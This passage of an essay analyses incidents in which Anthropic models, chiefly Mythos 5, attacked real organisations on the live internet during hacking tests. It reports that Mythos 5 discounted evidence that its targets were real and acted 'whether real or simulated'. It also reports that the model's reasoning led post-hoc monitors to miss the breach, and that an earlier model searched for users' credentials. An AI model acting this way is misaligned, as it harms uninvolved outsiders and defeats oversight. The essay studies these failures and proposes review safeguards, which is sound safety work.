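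On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of its July account. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what the models believed when its only evidence was the models' own statements. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

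The evidence against Mythos 5 came largely from resampling, in which researchers return the model to a point in the transcript, sometimes alter what it sees, and let it continue. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Mythos 5 treated only 1% of the results of its actions in these reruns as signs of a real system, while fresh copies of the same model, shown those results separately, judged 79% of them to be real.

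Part of that difference could have an innocent explanation. The fresh copies saw the results without the earlier context, so they may not have seen Anthropic's false assurance that the internet was unavailable. A model that trusts that assurance should reach a different conclusion from one that never received it.

The results from the altered transcripts are harder to dismiss. When researchers added stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm in 17% of runs, up from 10%, but its actions did not meaningfully change. In the original transcript, it had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It stopped reliably only when researchers told it unambiguously that it was affecting the real internet.

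Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to continue when given clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clearer instructions might well have prevented the incident.

In July, Anthropic said it was cautiously optimistic, partly because the research model had stopped its attack. When researchers reran the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic now says the original result may have been luck.

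A separate incident suggests that the wrong setting was not the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that case.

Both causes mattered in Irregular's tests. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests, one in 1,000 has an accidental internet connection, and a model attacks a real target in 80% of those cases. The company should expect 80 attacks. With a better model that attacks in 30% of those cases, it should expect 30. If engineers also reduce the accidental connections to one in 10,000, it should expect three. The 80% and 30% are close to the rates Anthropic found when it tested Mythos 5 and two newer models in a simulated version of the problem, though nobody knows how well those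 rates apply to real systems.

Misconfiguration explains how the models reached outside organisations, but not why Mythos 5 discounted so much evidence that those organisations were real. Anthropic's later account is more convincing than its first because the company tested the model's explanation instead of accepting it. The origin of the behaviour is still unclear, since Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training.

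The first explanation had spread by then. According to a list of criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this claim. By thezvi's summary, Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A company has to report quickly, before it knows everything, but a preliminary report should leave the cause open. Anthropic could have reported the wrong setting as fact and said it was still investigating what the models believed.

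Routine monitoring would have repeated the same mistake. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other main incidents. Separate monitors that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic had disclosed milder forms of both alignment problems in previous system cards. Mythos Preview, for example, had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Anthropic's pre-release tests still gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Vaughan's work raises the question of whether staff had come to regard the milder behaviour as normal. The public record doesn't show whether they had, but the testing record could have encouraged them to. Of the 141,006 runs in the first review, six led to a breach, or about one in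 23,500, so a team could have watched thousands of runs without seeing a breach.

### Sorting routine from exceptional changes

A developer can use the weaknesses in the five premises to decide which changes its ordinary procedures can handle. Before a change takes effect, staff should ask:

1. If it goes wrong, can the company undo the harm or keep it small?
2. Have staff tested this combination of model, tools and surroundings, including the combined effect of recent changes?
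3. Can they detect trouble and stop the system in time, using a method they have recently tried?
4. Do the test results, the experts' impressions and the record of past incidents agree?
5. Will the review finish first?

If every answer is yes, the change is routine. If the possible harm is small or reversible but the answer to another question is no, the change can stay in the normal class, but it should wait until staff can answer yes. If the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, a no to any other question makes the change exceptional, and it needs a written safety case and approval from someone independent of the team that wants to proceed.

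| Example | Reversible or small harm? | Main gap | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update that improves spreadsheet formulas, with the same tools and a 1% trial | Yes | None, if the tests cover the finished update | Routine |
| The GPT-4o update, just before launch | Mostly, on what OpenAI then knew | No sycophancy test, and experts' doubts conflicted with the numbers | Normal, but on hold |
| A new model's hacking test at an outside partner, without safeguards | No | Nobody has shown that the environment contains this model | Exceptional |

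The spreadsheet update could even become a pre-approved standard change after several similar releases without incident. That approval should lapse if the developer adds a tool or trains the model in a new way.

For GPT-4o, a few days of targeted testing would probably have been enough, without involving the board. The same update would be harder to treat as reversible today. OpenAI now knows that many people use ChatGPT for personal advice, so the update could do lasting harm to someone in a crisis. A change can move into a stricter class because the users have changed, even if the engineering work is the same.

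The hacking test has to be treated as an exceptional case for each new model, although it looks like the most routine of the three because Anthropic had run such tests since February 2025. The harm would fall on outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and nobody can tell from earlier runs with weaker models whether the environment will contain a stronger one. Further runs of the same model in the same environment can become routine once the partner has checked every route to the internet and the model has failed in serious attempts to escape.

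Stopping any of these changes should itself be a standard change, approved in advance and practised often.
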